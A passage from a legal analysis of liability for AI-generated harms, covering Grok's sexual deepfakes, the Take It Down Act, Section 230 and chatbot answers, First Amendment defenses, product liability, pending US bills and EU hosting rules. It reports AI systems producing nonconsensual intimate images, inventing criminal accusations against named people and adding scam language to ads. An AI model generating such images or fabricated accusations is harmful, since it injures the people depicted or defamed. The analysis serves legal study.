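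xAI's position is that responsibility lies with the people who typed the requests. Police have arrested several users for making child abuse images with Grok, in some cases after X itself reported them, according to Techdirt. In July 2026 the company sued a South Carolina man for allegedly doing the same. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out that it was then defending suits that argue the opposite. Both sides can be right, since a user can commit a crime with a tool that its maker should have designed better.

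In Britain, Ofcom opened an investigation into X on January 12 under the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires social networks to assess the risk of illegal content, prevent it where proportionate and remove it quickly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) puts the maximum fine at £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October the regulator dropped the parts about children's access to pornography for the time being, after X closed a gap in its age checks, but continued investigating illegal content. It had not yet made a provisional finding.

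British law has the same gap as the American removal procedure. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for making illegal images, because the Online Safety Act covers what users share with each other and what search services find. The Act generally doesn't cover a picture that a chatbot creates for one person without searching the web, unless the picture is pornographic, in which case the provider must check users' ages. Britain's data protection regulator doesn't face that limit and is investigating X and xAI over their use of personal data.

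| Authority | Law | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | City consumer protection ordinance | Sued in March 2026 |
| Virginia and Oregon | State consumer protection statutes | Sued in November 2026 |
| Ofcom (UK) | Online Safety Act | Narrowed its investigation in October 2026 |
| Information Commissioner's Office (UK) | Data protection law | Opened an investigation in February 2026 |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Opened an investigation in January 2026, undecided on December 3 |

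### Laws against making the image

Britain closed part of the gap with the criminal law. Sharing an intimate image without consent, including an AI-generated one, was already a crime there. Since February 6, 2026, it has also been a crime to create one or to request its creation. Because requests are covered, a court doesn't have to decide whether the user or the program made the picture. Someone who asks a chatbot for a nude picture of Tarrant commits the offense even if nobody else sees it. The British definition also includes images of people wearing only underwear, so it covers more of what Grok produced than the American definition does, although whether it covers swimwear is less clear.

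The DEFIANCE Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let the person shown in a sexual deepfake sue anyone who knowingly shares the image, makes or keeps it intending to share it, or solicits and receives it. Damages would start at $150,000 without proof of loss and rise to $250,000 if the image was connected with assault, stalking or harassment. The Senate passed the bill unanimously on January 13, 2026, while the Grok images were in the news, but it doesn't appear to have become law. It would give Tarrant a claim against the user who got her picture in a private chat, if she found out about it. It would help her less against the provider, since the company could again argue that nobody there knowingly produced the picture.

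Three new provisions of the EU's AI Act that target tools for making sexual deepfakes took effect on December 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) describes the agreement behind them. A company may not put an AI system on the European market for the purpose of generating nonconsensual intimate images or child abuse material, and it may not market one without reasonable safety measures against such use. Organizations that use AI systems may not generate these images either. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an edit doesn't count as manipulation if it exposes no more of the body and doesn't change the sexual content, so brightening an existing photograph doesn't count. Breaking the AI Act's prohibitions can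 cost a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

The requirement of reasonable safety measures matters most for a product like Grok. Tennessee's law on cloned voices and the NO FAKES bill both spare general-purpose tools, because liability depends on what a tool is mainly for. Grok is mainly for things other than deepfakes, but in Europe that is no longer a defense if its safeguards are poor. Regulators don't need to find an employee who knew about a particular image. They will have to decide how many failures are reasonable, since no filter catches every request. The AI Act doesn't apply to people who use AI privately, so it leaves them to national criminal law. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another prohibition when it had not yet enforced the rules it already had against X.

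In the United States, a ban on tools that make sexual deepfakes must comply with the First Amendment. Minnesota passed such a ban, and xAI sued in July 2026 to overturn it. Techdirt editor Mike Masnick thinks people should shun both these apps and Grok, but he considers the law "ridiculously overbroad". Software that can draw a nude body has lawful uses in art and medicine, and any law that bans what a tool can do, rather than what someone does with it, restricts those uses too.

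### The objection to the 48-hour deadline

Miers accepts that intimate image abuse is a serious harm but calls the Take It Down Act "a weapon of mass censorship". The text of the Act gives her a good deal of support. Its criminal part excludes images of public concern and good-faith disclosures to police, courts and doctors, but the removal procedure has none of these exceptions. A politician could demand the removal of a newsworthy photograph that was legal to publish. The platform doesn't have to tell the person who posted it, there is no counter-notice, and the Act sets no penalty for a false request. The Act also protects a platform from liability if it removes lawful material in good faith because the publication looked unlawful.

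A moderator can see that a picture shows nudity but not whether the person in it agreed. Suppose he thinks a removal request has a 1% chance of being justified. If the FTC penalized every wrongful refusal, keeping the picture up would cost the platform $531 on average, while removing it would cost nothing. The FTC can't pursue every refusal, and a platform with good evidence of consent can argue that it complied reasonably. But collecting that evidence within 48 hours costs money, and most pictures don't earn enough to cover it. Critics also worry about selective enforcement, since President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself.

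Defenders of the Act reply that a slower procedure would not help victims. A fake picture of a student can spread through her school in an evening, and a later court ruling in her favor will not make anyone forget it. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, defends the Act as giving families recourse when "anyone can be targeted". Wrongful removals also tend to do less damage here than in copyright, where a false notice can suppress a critical article or a competitor's product. Most wrongly removed images will be nude pictures of someone who signed a statement objecting to them.

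The reply justifies the deadline but not the lack of safeguards. Congress could extend the public-concern exception to the removal procedure, penalize people who knowingly send false requests, and let the person who posted the image object afterward. The person objecting will sometimes be the abuser, so the copyright counter-notice is a poor model for that last change. The image should stay down while the platform considers the objection, and the platform shouldn't give the victim's contact details to the person who posted it.

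## Section 230, free speech and product liability in the United States

The Take It Down Act is unusual because Section 230 normally lets an American host ignore complaints about a user's post. The provider of the chatbot that accused Dora Tarrant would like the same protection for the chatbot's answer, and its chances of getting it depend on who supplied the words.

### What counts as somebody else's information

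Section 230's protection covers only "information provided by another information content provider". The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) quotes the statute's definition of an information content provider, which includes anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Two parties can therefore be providers of the same statement, and a host that helps create a defamatory post loses its protection. Read literally, "in part" would leave hosts with very little protection, since every site formats and arranges what its users write.

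In 2008 the Ninth Circuit set a threshold for losing Section 230 protection, in a case about Roommates.com, a site for finding housemates. The site made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, then matched them by their answers. Fair housing groups called this illegal discrimination. The judges held that a service loses protection if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct", and that the compulsory questions did so. The site kept its protection for a blank box in which users could write whatever they liked. The judges also gave an example that suits AI well. An editor who corrects the spelling in a user's message stays protected, but one who deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal an artwork is responsible for the libel.

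Section 230 is a defense, so a company that invokes it has to prove that it applies. According to the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026), plaintiffs can survive an early motion by pleading facts that might defeat the defense.

### Four answers about Tarrant

Suppose a blogger writes that Tarrant's former manager accuses her of hiding income, and the accusation is false. A user then asks a chatbot about Tarrant's finances.

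| Answer | What the chatbot writes | Who supplied the damaging part | Does Section 230 protect the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim quotation | The blogger's sentence in quotation marks, with a link | The blogger | Very probably |
| Faithful summary | "A former manager has alleged that she concealed earnings" | The blogger | Probably, but the point is unsettled |
| Summary with an added falsehood | "She concealed earnings, and a court convicted her in 2019" | The blogger and the model | Not for what the model added |
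| Pure invention | "A court convicted her of fraud in 2019", though nobody ever wrote that | The model | Almost certainly not |

With the quotation, the provider is in much the same position as a search engine, though there is some doubt even here because American courts disagree about automated selection. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) contrasts two rulings. In 2024 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, let a claim proceed over TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous video to a child, reasoning that a curated feed can be the platform's own product. In 2025 New York judges treated recommendations as protected editing.

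The quotation is also harder to defend if the model recites it from its training data. The provider has to prove that somebody else wrote the sentence, and a chatbot that searches the web can log the page it used, but recall leaves no such record. In 2003 the Ninth Circuit added that the source must have appeared to offer the material for publication online, a requirement that a blogger plainly meets but the author of a private letter that ended up in a scanned archive does not.

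Summaries are the hard case. When a model summarizes a blogger's accusation, it writes the sentence, so it is literally responsible for creating it "in part". But the accusation came from the blogger, and under *Roommates.com* the new wording shouldn't matter if it adds nothing unlawful. Providers can also argue that summarizing is digesting, since the statute protects suppliers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Gorsuch referred to that list and remarked that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond digesting, as GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* recounts. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) says courts have yet to decide how to treat summaries, and warns that even a summary of customer reviews might count as new content. Providers deserve to win on faithful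 summaries, since the victim can still sue the person who made the accusation.

Like the editor who deleted "not", the model in the third answer changed the meaning of the source text. It turned an allegation into a fact and added a conviction. If the complaints by James Keene and Wolf River Electric are accurate, the false Overviews about them are of the same kind, because the linked pages didn't contain the accusations.

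The user is the only other person who could have supplied the invented claim, and the user merely asked a question. The provider's position is stronger if the user asked for an article calling Tarrant a tax cheat, because the user then supplied the accusation. It weakens again if the model adds an invented trial, judge and sentence.

When one X user posts a fake video and another asks Grok whether it is real, the company hosts the video and generates the reply beneath it. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*, argues that Section 230 looks less straightforward in that setting. The company would have to argue that the video came from the user and the reply from somebody else, and the second argument is much weaker.

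### Bouck v. Meta

The most discussed ruling so far, in *Bouck v. Meta*, concerns advertisements. The plaintiffs had clicked on Facebook and Instagram ads for investment groups, where swindlers persuaded them to buy a Chinese penny stock. Some of the ads appeared to show Savita Subramanian, a well-known Bank of America strategist, offering stock tips. The share price rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in about a week and then collapsed to 15 cents. The investors put their losses at more than $300 million.

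They alleged that the scammers had used Meta's own advertising tools. One of these, Advantage+ Creative, uses generative AI to write new text and alter images, and the plaintiffs counted at least 86 variations of the Subramanian ads. Meta answered that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied the message. In March 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in San Francisco refused to dismiss the case. He relied partly on a test by a Reuters journalist, who had asked the tool for an ad about earning 10 percent a week. The tool produced the ad and added lines about "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg wrote that the scammers would have inspired such language, but that it was "still the creation of Meta".

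On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, but allowed the plaintiffs to try again. They were financial advisers whose names and faces scammers had used in similar ads. They alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads, and Seeborg held that Section 230 protects Meta from liability for spreading content that others created.

Eric Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), suggests one reading of *Bouck*, under which the statute covers verbatim repetition but not anything the model creates. On that reading, the faithful summary about Tarrant would lose its protection. *Roommates.com* supports a different result, because its test is whether the new words made the statement unlawful. Seeborg did not separate that question very carefully from whether the words were new. The scammers had promised absurd returns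 before any tool reworded the promise. He could still reasonably let the case continue, since a "proven system" is a further lie, but a judge considering a harmless paraphrase shouldn't treat *Bouck* as deciding her case.

Seeborg's remarks on knowledge may prove as important to claimants. Meta argued that it didn't know what the ads contained because automated systems had reviewed them. Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to use software and so couldn't plead ignorance, and that the ads were ridiculous enough for a jury to infer actual knowledge. Goldman objects that the judge never properly examined when a machine can be said to know something. Seeborg's reasoning is sound for an ad that anyone would recognize as a scam. It doesn't help Tarrant much, because a sentence about a fraud conviction looks ordinary, and a program would need court records to detect that it was false.

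Tushnet, in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), thought the March ruling should worry many company boards. But it is an early ruling that binds no other judge, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out, and less than three months later the Northern District of California dismissed the suit in its *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026). The court accepted Meta's argument that if it had helped write the ads, as the plaintiffs claimed, the suit was about Meta's own false statements in connection with buying shares. A 1998 federal law bars large state-law class actions of that kind. Another judge dismissed two similar suits in July for the same reason.

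Appeals courts will probably take a long time to settle these questions. On August 10, 2026, in a case about other claims against Meta, the Ninth Circuit held that a company can't immediately appeal when a judge denies it Section 230 protection (Nguyen (2026), in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticizes the decision for exposing small services to long and expensive suits. Under the ruling, an AI provider that loses an early motion must go through discovery, and perhaps a trial, before a higher court considers the question, and many will settle before then.

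### Whether a model only repeats its training data

Courts decided the best-known early chatbot suits without relying on Section 230. Quinn Emanuel observes that plaintiffs have mostly framed these cases around design, negligence and ordinary defamation. Google's motion to dismiss Robby Starbuck's suit in Delaware didn't rest on Section 230 either, although the statute would have ended the case if it applied. Google may have thought the argument weak, or preferred not to risk an unfavorable ruling that other claimants could cite.

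Jess Miers, who criticized the Take It Down Act, argued in 2023 that Section 230 should protect chatbots because they produce nothing until a person prompts them, and because their output derives from text other people wrote, much as a search engine's snippets and suggestions do. She also argued that small developers couldn't afford to defend suits over every bad answer and would restrict their products instead. Collin Walke, a data privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that he expected courts to extend the protection as far as they can, because some have already excused companies whose algorithms are "content neutral".

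Eugene Volokh answers that people also make sentences by rearranging words they have met elsewhere, and this doesn't excuse them from libel. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* endorses his argument. He is right about accusations that a model invents. If "Tarrant" and "convicted of fraud" each appear in the training data but never together, no third party supplied the accusation. *Defamation by chatbot* adds that the statute's separate protection for moderating content in good faith wouldn't cover a chatbot's own statements, since it applies to decisions about other people's material. That protection does cover a service that uses AI to remove posts, as a California judge has held for X.

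*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley, 2023) argues that models should have no blanket immunity, and that the result in each case will depend on how engineers built the system. A tool that retrieves and copies a passage has a far better claim to protection than one that writes its own text. This approach follows the statute more closely than a categorical answer either way. It also gives companies a reason to build systems that quote, which would help readers check accusations against their sources. The drawback is that judges would need expert evidence about software before ruling on a defense that Congress meant to end cases early.

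Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 in response to a New York ruling that had treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher because it moderated its message boards. The law protected hosts so that they could remove some posts without being liable for the rest. An AI provider can't read every answer, just as a host can't read every post, but the provider can change the system that writes the answers. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) finds that judges have become more reluctant to apply the protection to generative AI, at least at the first stage of a case.

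### Publicity claims and the intellectual-property exception

Section 230's exception for "any law pertaining to intellectual property" lets copyright owners sue a host, subject to the takedown rules. A person whose face or voice appears in a user's post can do the same in some courts but not in others.

The Ninth Circuit held in 2007 that Section 230's intellectual property exception covers only federal law, since subjecting platforms to 50 sets of state law would undermine the protection. The financial advisers in *Suddeth* lost their publicity claims against Meta under that rule. They also lost a federal claim for false endorsement, because the Northern District of California found it didn't rest on an established right such as a patent, copyright or trademark. The Third Circuit disagreed about state law in 2021, in a suit by Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia television presenter who had found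 a security camera photograph of herself in a dating advertisement on Facebook. Two of the three judges held that her state right of publicity counted as intellectual property, so Section 230 didn't bar her suit.

The Third Circuit's reading fits the text better, because the exception refers to "any law" and Congress wrote "Federal" or "State" elsewhere in the same section when it wanted to be specific. The Ninth Circuit's reading has a practical advantage, since the right of publicity varies so much from state to state that a host can hardly follow every version.

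Tarrant could therefore sue the video site over her cloned voice in Pennsylvania but not in California, if a Pennsylvania court had jurisdiction over the site. The judges in Hepp's case dismissed the claims against other websites because those sites had too little connection with the state, and many platforms' terms require users to sue in California. She wouldn't need the exception to sue the company whose program made the clip, provided a court agreed that the company had helped to create it.

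### Speech without a speaker

A provider that can't use Section 230 may turn to the First Amendment, which prevents the government, including its courts, from punishing most speech. The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, took his own life after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot modeled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) describes how the company compared the chatbot to characters in video games, which the Supreme Court has held are protected speech.

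In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, in Florida, let most of the case go forward. She was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She left the question undecided, although news reports often presented her decision as a ruling that chatbots have no free speech protection. She also accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's output, as the Free Speech Center reported.

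The dispute is partly about who would hold the free speech right, though nobody seriously proposes that the model would. Garcia's lawyers cited a 1983 case in which the owners of Blackie, a "talking" cat, challenged a city's business license. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* reports that the judges doubted Blackie had free speech rights. Character Technologies called the comparison misplaced. The company has a more serious claim to the right itself, since its staff chose the training data and wrote the instructions. That claim is strong when the staff deliberately shaped an answer but weak when the answer surprised them. Justice Barrett raised a similar doubt in 2024 about algorithms that go beyond carrying out a human editor's choices.

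The users' right is the most promising of the three. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. The decision rested on the rights of the people receiving the mail, so it didn't matter whether the foreign senders had any. A person who asks a chatbot to explain a tax proposal has the same interest in reading the answer, whoever or whatever wrote it.

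TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, filed a brief for the other side. It argued that output lacks the human intent that makes words expressive, and that the First Amendment should follow copyright law, which does not protect work that no human made. The parallel is weak because copyright decides whom to reward, and leaving a picture unowned takes nothing from the public. The First Amendment restrains the government, and if it did not cover outputs, a state could forbid chatbots to criticize its governor. FIRE, a free speech group, also filed a brief, and its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* faults Conway for a cursory analysis. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she was wrong.

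Whether a chatbot's answer is speech would decide how much Tarrant has to prove. The actual malice rule comes from the First Amendment, so if the answer isn't speech, the Constitution wouldn't require her to find an employee who knew the conviction was false, and a state could let her win by proving negligence or even less. Providers therefore have a lot to lose in cases like Garcia's, even those that don't involve reputation. If judges instead rely on users' right to receive information, they will probably keep the rule, since the Supreme Court created it to protect public debate, which involves readers as well as speakers. That right wouldn't protect a provider that knew the accusation was false, because no one has a constitutional right to receive a knowing libel.

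A company that invokes Section 230 must argue that the output is someone else's, while a First Amendment defense is easier if the output is its own. The two defenses can be combined, since *The New York Times* won on First Amendment grounds in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) over an advertisement that other people had written. But a company might also lose both. In August 2026 a California judge held that the feeds of Meta and other platforms merely reflect users' interests and so aren't the platforms' own speech, a ruling now on appeal. Crowell & Moring warns that AI features that add to users' material may get neither form of protection. Losing both would be consistent, because a company can be responsible for making a product without expressing anything through it.

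The Garcia case won't produce an appeal on these questions, because the parties agreed in January 2026 to settle. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). People whose claims it hasn't settled must now compete with its other creditors.

### Treating the chatbot as a product

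Product liability lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective product. She must identify the defect, such as a dangerous design or a missing warning, and show that it caused her injury. Under strict liability she needn't prove carelessness, knowledge or intent, so it doesn't matter that the content had no human speaker.

A product liability claim can avoid Section 230. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let parents sue Snap after their sons died in a speeding car. The parents alleged that Snapchat's speed filter, which displayed how fast a user was moving, encouraged reckless driving. The court reasoned that the claim concerned Snap's duty as a designer and didn't depend on anything a user had posted. Judge Conway similarly treated Character.AI as a product, but only so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas and expressions in it.

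A false accusation is expression, which makes a product liability claim difficult for Tarrant. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit heard a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. The court held that strict liability covers a book as a physical object but not the information in it. If injured readers couldn't use product liability against the publisher, a singer with a damaged reputation has a poor chance. She might describe the defect as the lack of any check that a source supports an accusation, which sounds more like an engineering flaw, but her injury would still be to her reputation.

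Product liability mainly compensates for physical injury and property damage. Under the economic loss rule, American judges generally refuse to award tort damages for purely financial losses, and they leave damaged reputations to defamation law. Seeborg let the *Bouck* investors pursue negligence despite that rule because their contract with Meta didn't cover the conduct. On The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh doubted this because California's highest court has applied the rule to people with no contract between them.

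Public figures also can't avoid the actual malice rule by suing under a different legal theory. When the preacher Jerry Falwell sued *Hustler* magazine for emotional distress over an obscene parody, the Supreme Court held in 1988 that he had to meet the same standard as in a libel case. A product claim would add little for Tarrant's accountant, who already needs to prove only negligence. People depicted in fake sexual images may do better with a product claim, because their injuries include severe distress and the defect is a missing safeguard. Four of them are suing xAI over Grok in San José, and the company wants to move the case to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

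### Three bills

Congress has considered three different changes to these rules.

| Bill | Main change | Effect on a chatbot's provider | Effect on the host of a user's post | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Removes Section 230 from claims that involve a service's generative AI | Confirms that it has no protection | None, unless the host's own AI tools played a part | Senator Ted Cruz blocked it in 2023 |
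| AI LEAD Act | Classifies AI systems as products and lets victims sue under federal law | New liability for defects | None, unless it also supplies AI | Introduced in September 2025; gained sponsors in March 2026 |
| Sunset Section 230 Act | Repeals Section 230 two years after enactment | Removes a defense that probably never covered inventions | Removes its main defense | Introduced in December 2025 and sent to the Senate Commerce Committee |

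The first bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have settled whether Section 230 protects a service when its AI invents an accusation. But it was too broad, because it covered any claim whose underlying conduct involved the service's "use or provision" of generative AI. A video site that added machine-written captions might have lost protection for the user's video as well. A narrower version could remove protection only for content that originates with the system, and let courts apply the *Roommates.com* test to faithful summaries.

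The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, responds to the deaths of teenagers who had used chatbots. It would allow claims for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises and unreasonably dangerous products. The National Law Review reports that individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could all sue, within four years, and that the bill would reach harm that occurred before it became law. A company that deploys someone else's model could ask a judge to dismiss it from the case if the developer is available and solvent. That rule is sensible for a small business using another company's chatbot, but it leaves the victim dependent on the developer's finances. The bill would help Tarrant only if its final text treats damage to reputation as harm. Even then, she would still have to find an employee who knew the statement was false, because Congress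 can't repeal the actual malice rule by statute.

Repealing Section 230 has the broadest support of the three. The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) lists ten senators from both parties, and the Commerce Committee held a hearing on the law in March 2026. The sponsors argue in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* that people harmed online should be able to take companies to court. None of the three has become law. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated in August, listed only the Take It Down Act as enacted. Like the NO FAKES Act, the pending bills lapse when this Congress ends, which is also when Durbin leaves the Senate. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*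 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They have promised to investigate technology companies, but opinion on Section 230 doesn't split strictly along party lines, and any bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

Repealing Section 230 would affect hosts more than AI companies. Judges would have to return to the cases from before 1996. In 1991, a New York judge excused the online service CompuServe because it didn't know about the libel, just as a bookshop doesn't know the contents of every book. Prodigy lost in 1995 because it moderated what its users posted. If judges followed the CompuServe case, Tarrant's letter could expose the video site to liability, so the site would have a strong reason to delete the post as soon as she wrote. It would have the same reason to delete an accurate report when a real fraudster complained.

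## Host exemptions and liability rules in the EU, the UK and India

If American judges returned to the CompuServe rule, a letter of complaint could decide whether a host was liable for a user's post. The European Union adopted a similar rule in 2000. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) contains the current version, which protects three activities on different conditions.

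| Protected activity | Example | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mere conduit (transmitting information) | An internet access provider | It doesn't start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change the information |
| Caching (storing information briefly to speed up transmission) | A network that keeps copies of websites close to their readers | It doesn't change the information, and it deletes its copy on learning that the original has gone |
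| Hosting (storing information at a user's request) | A social network or video site | It doesn't know about the illegal content, or removes it promptly on finding out |

Except where a service only supplies network access, all three exemptions cover information "provided by a recipient of the service", meaning a user. It doesn't matter who or what created the information. If a fan uploads a clip of Dora Tarrant's cloned voice to a video site, the fan has provided the clip even though a program made it, so the site keeps its exemption until it learns that the clip is illegal.

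When a chatbot answers in its own window, the answer comes from the provider's system, and the user supplies only the question. Under Recital 18, part of the explanatory preamble to the EU's Digital Services Act, the liability exemptions don't cover information that comes from the service itself. The recital mentions material developed under the service's editorial responsibility only as an example, so a provider can't claim an exemption by showing that no editor read the answer.

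Providers can cite recital 28, which lists search engines among the services that may be exempt if they work as a conduit, a cache or a host. That might protect an assistant that copies a paragraph from a website and links to it, but it is much less likely to protect a paraphrase, because neither a conduit nor a cache may modify the information. The preamble allows technical changes that leave the information intact, and rewriting a paragraph goes further. A faithful summary of a blogger's accusation is therefore riskier in Europe than in the United States, where new wording that adds nothing unlawful is probably still protected.

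Under the Act, a provider that loses an exemption is liable only if other EU or national law makes it so. Tarrant would therefore still need a claim under, for example, the German Civil Code. Article 6(4) lets courts order even an exempt host to stop an infringement. LG München I refused Google the hosting exemption, and it also relied on Article 6(4) to find that the Act leaves German claims for such orders intact.

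### Hosts that help to make the post

A host loses its exemption if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of the information or control over it. The EU Court of Justice developed this test before generative AI was widely used. In 2010 it held that Google could be exempt for the keywords its advertisers chose if its role was "merely technical, automatic and passive". A year later it held that eBay would lose protection for listings it had helped sellers optimize or promote. In 2021 it held that YouTube didn't lose protection merely by indexing and recommending videos.

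A platform with a built-in generator is closer to eBay. If a user asks the site's AI tool for a caption and posts the result, the site will argue that the user provided the caption by choosing to publish it. A claimant can answer that the site wrote the caption, which is a more active role than promoting a seller's listing. The site cannot make its argument when its chatbot posts publicly under the chatbot's own account, as Grok does on X, because the user has provided only a request.

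A complaint must explain why a user's post is illegal, give the post's exact location and state that the sender believes the complaint is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. The complaint gives the host knowledge only if a diligent host could recognize the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". Tarrant's court certificate should meet that test for a post about the fraud conviction. If the post claims that she mistreated a nanny, the host will probably keep its exemption even if it leaves the post up.

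Copies and rewordings are harder to deal with, because Article 8 forbids any general duty to monitor what users store. The EU Court of Justice reached a compromise in 2019, in a case that the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek brought against Facebook over an insulting post. A national court may order a host to remove identical posts, whoever uploads them, and equivalent ones that the host can find without judging each one afresh. Such an order would cover a post that changed "convicted of fraud" to "found guilty of fraud", but probably not a new story about swindled investors.

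### ChatGPT as a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission decided that ChatGPT counts as a "very large online search engine", a category in the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to receive such a designation, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The Act's strictest duties apply to search engines and platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Hajdari's (2026) *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, OpenAI had reported an average of about 159 million for ChatGPT's search function. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web in response to prompts.

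From January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data. It can be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, cites Politico's reporting that conversations remain largely uncovered. On that reading, a request for the names of the candidates in a local election falls under the Digital Services Act, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think that the Commission's decision does not separate search from conversation. They add that OpenAI must also assess "related systems", which could include the chat function. The Commission had issued only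 a brief press statement, not the decision itself, when the Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, published comments by its researcher Tobias Mast.

Stan argues that the Commission had good reason not to label ChatGPT a very large online platform. Platform law protects companies that host other people's content, so the label would have implied that a model's output comes from a third party. This is a fair worry, but the search engine label raises it too, because the Act defines a search engine as a kind of "intermediary service" and OpenAI could cite that definition in court. The exemptions, however, depend on what a service technically does with particular information, whatever its label. A judge can accept that ChatGPT is a search engine when it returns links and still hold that OpenAI provided the sentence about Tarrant's conviction.

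The designation gives Tarrant no claim of her own. The Act requires hosts to run a complaint form for illegal content, so on its wording the video site must have one, but the chatbot need not have one for its answers. Tarrant might benefit indirectly from the research provisions. Robby Starbuck's difficulty in Delaware was that only Google knew how many people had seen the false statements about him. Researchers vetted by the regulators could ask OpenAI for data on how often its system produces criminal accusations against named people, and a published rate would be useful evidence for any claimant. The researchers would need to show that their project concerns a risk to society as a whole, and users' privacy would limit the data they received.

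Google Search has had the same status since 2023. In March 2024 the Commission asked Google, Microsoft's Bing and several social networks how they were managing risks from generative AI, including invented answers, so it already treats AI features as part of the service it supervises. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using the research provisions to investigate whether AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* expects other assistants with live web search to study the decision closely, because the Commission looked at what the service does, whatever its maker calls it.

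### *Russmedia* and checks before publication

On August 1, 2018, somebody used the Romanian website publi24.ro to post an advertisement that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site's owner, Russmedia Digital, removed it quickly when she complained, but other websites had already copied it, according to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers. She sued Russmedia and won at first instance. Agence Europe's *CJEU rules that an advertising website can be held responsible* reports that an appeal court then cleared the company as a mere host. A higher Romanian court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice.

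On December 2, 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Russmedia was responsible, jointly with the advertiser, for the personal data in the advertisement. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that a marketplace is jointly responsible when it uses the personal data in its users' posts for its own commercial purposes. Russmedia's terms let it copy, alter and pass on what users posted. Under the court's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), such a marketplace must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data before publishing them, and check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. If neither is true, it must refuse the advertisement. It must also take security measures against copying by other sites.

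The CJEU held that Russmedia could not rely on the hosting exemption. Heuking's *CJEU denies hosting safe harbour for GDPR infringements* (2026) reads the ruling as applying equally to the exemption in the Digital Services Act. The court also denied that checking for sensitive advertisements amounts to general monitoring, although a site probably cannot find them without looking at every advertisement.

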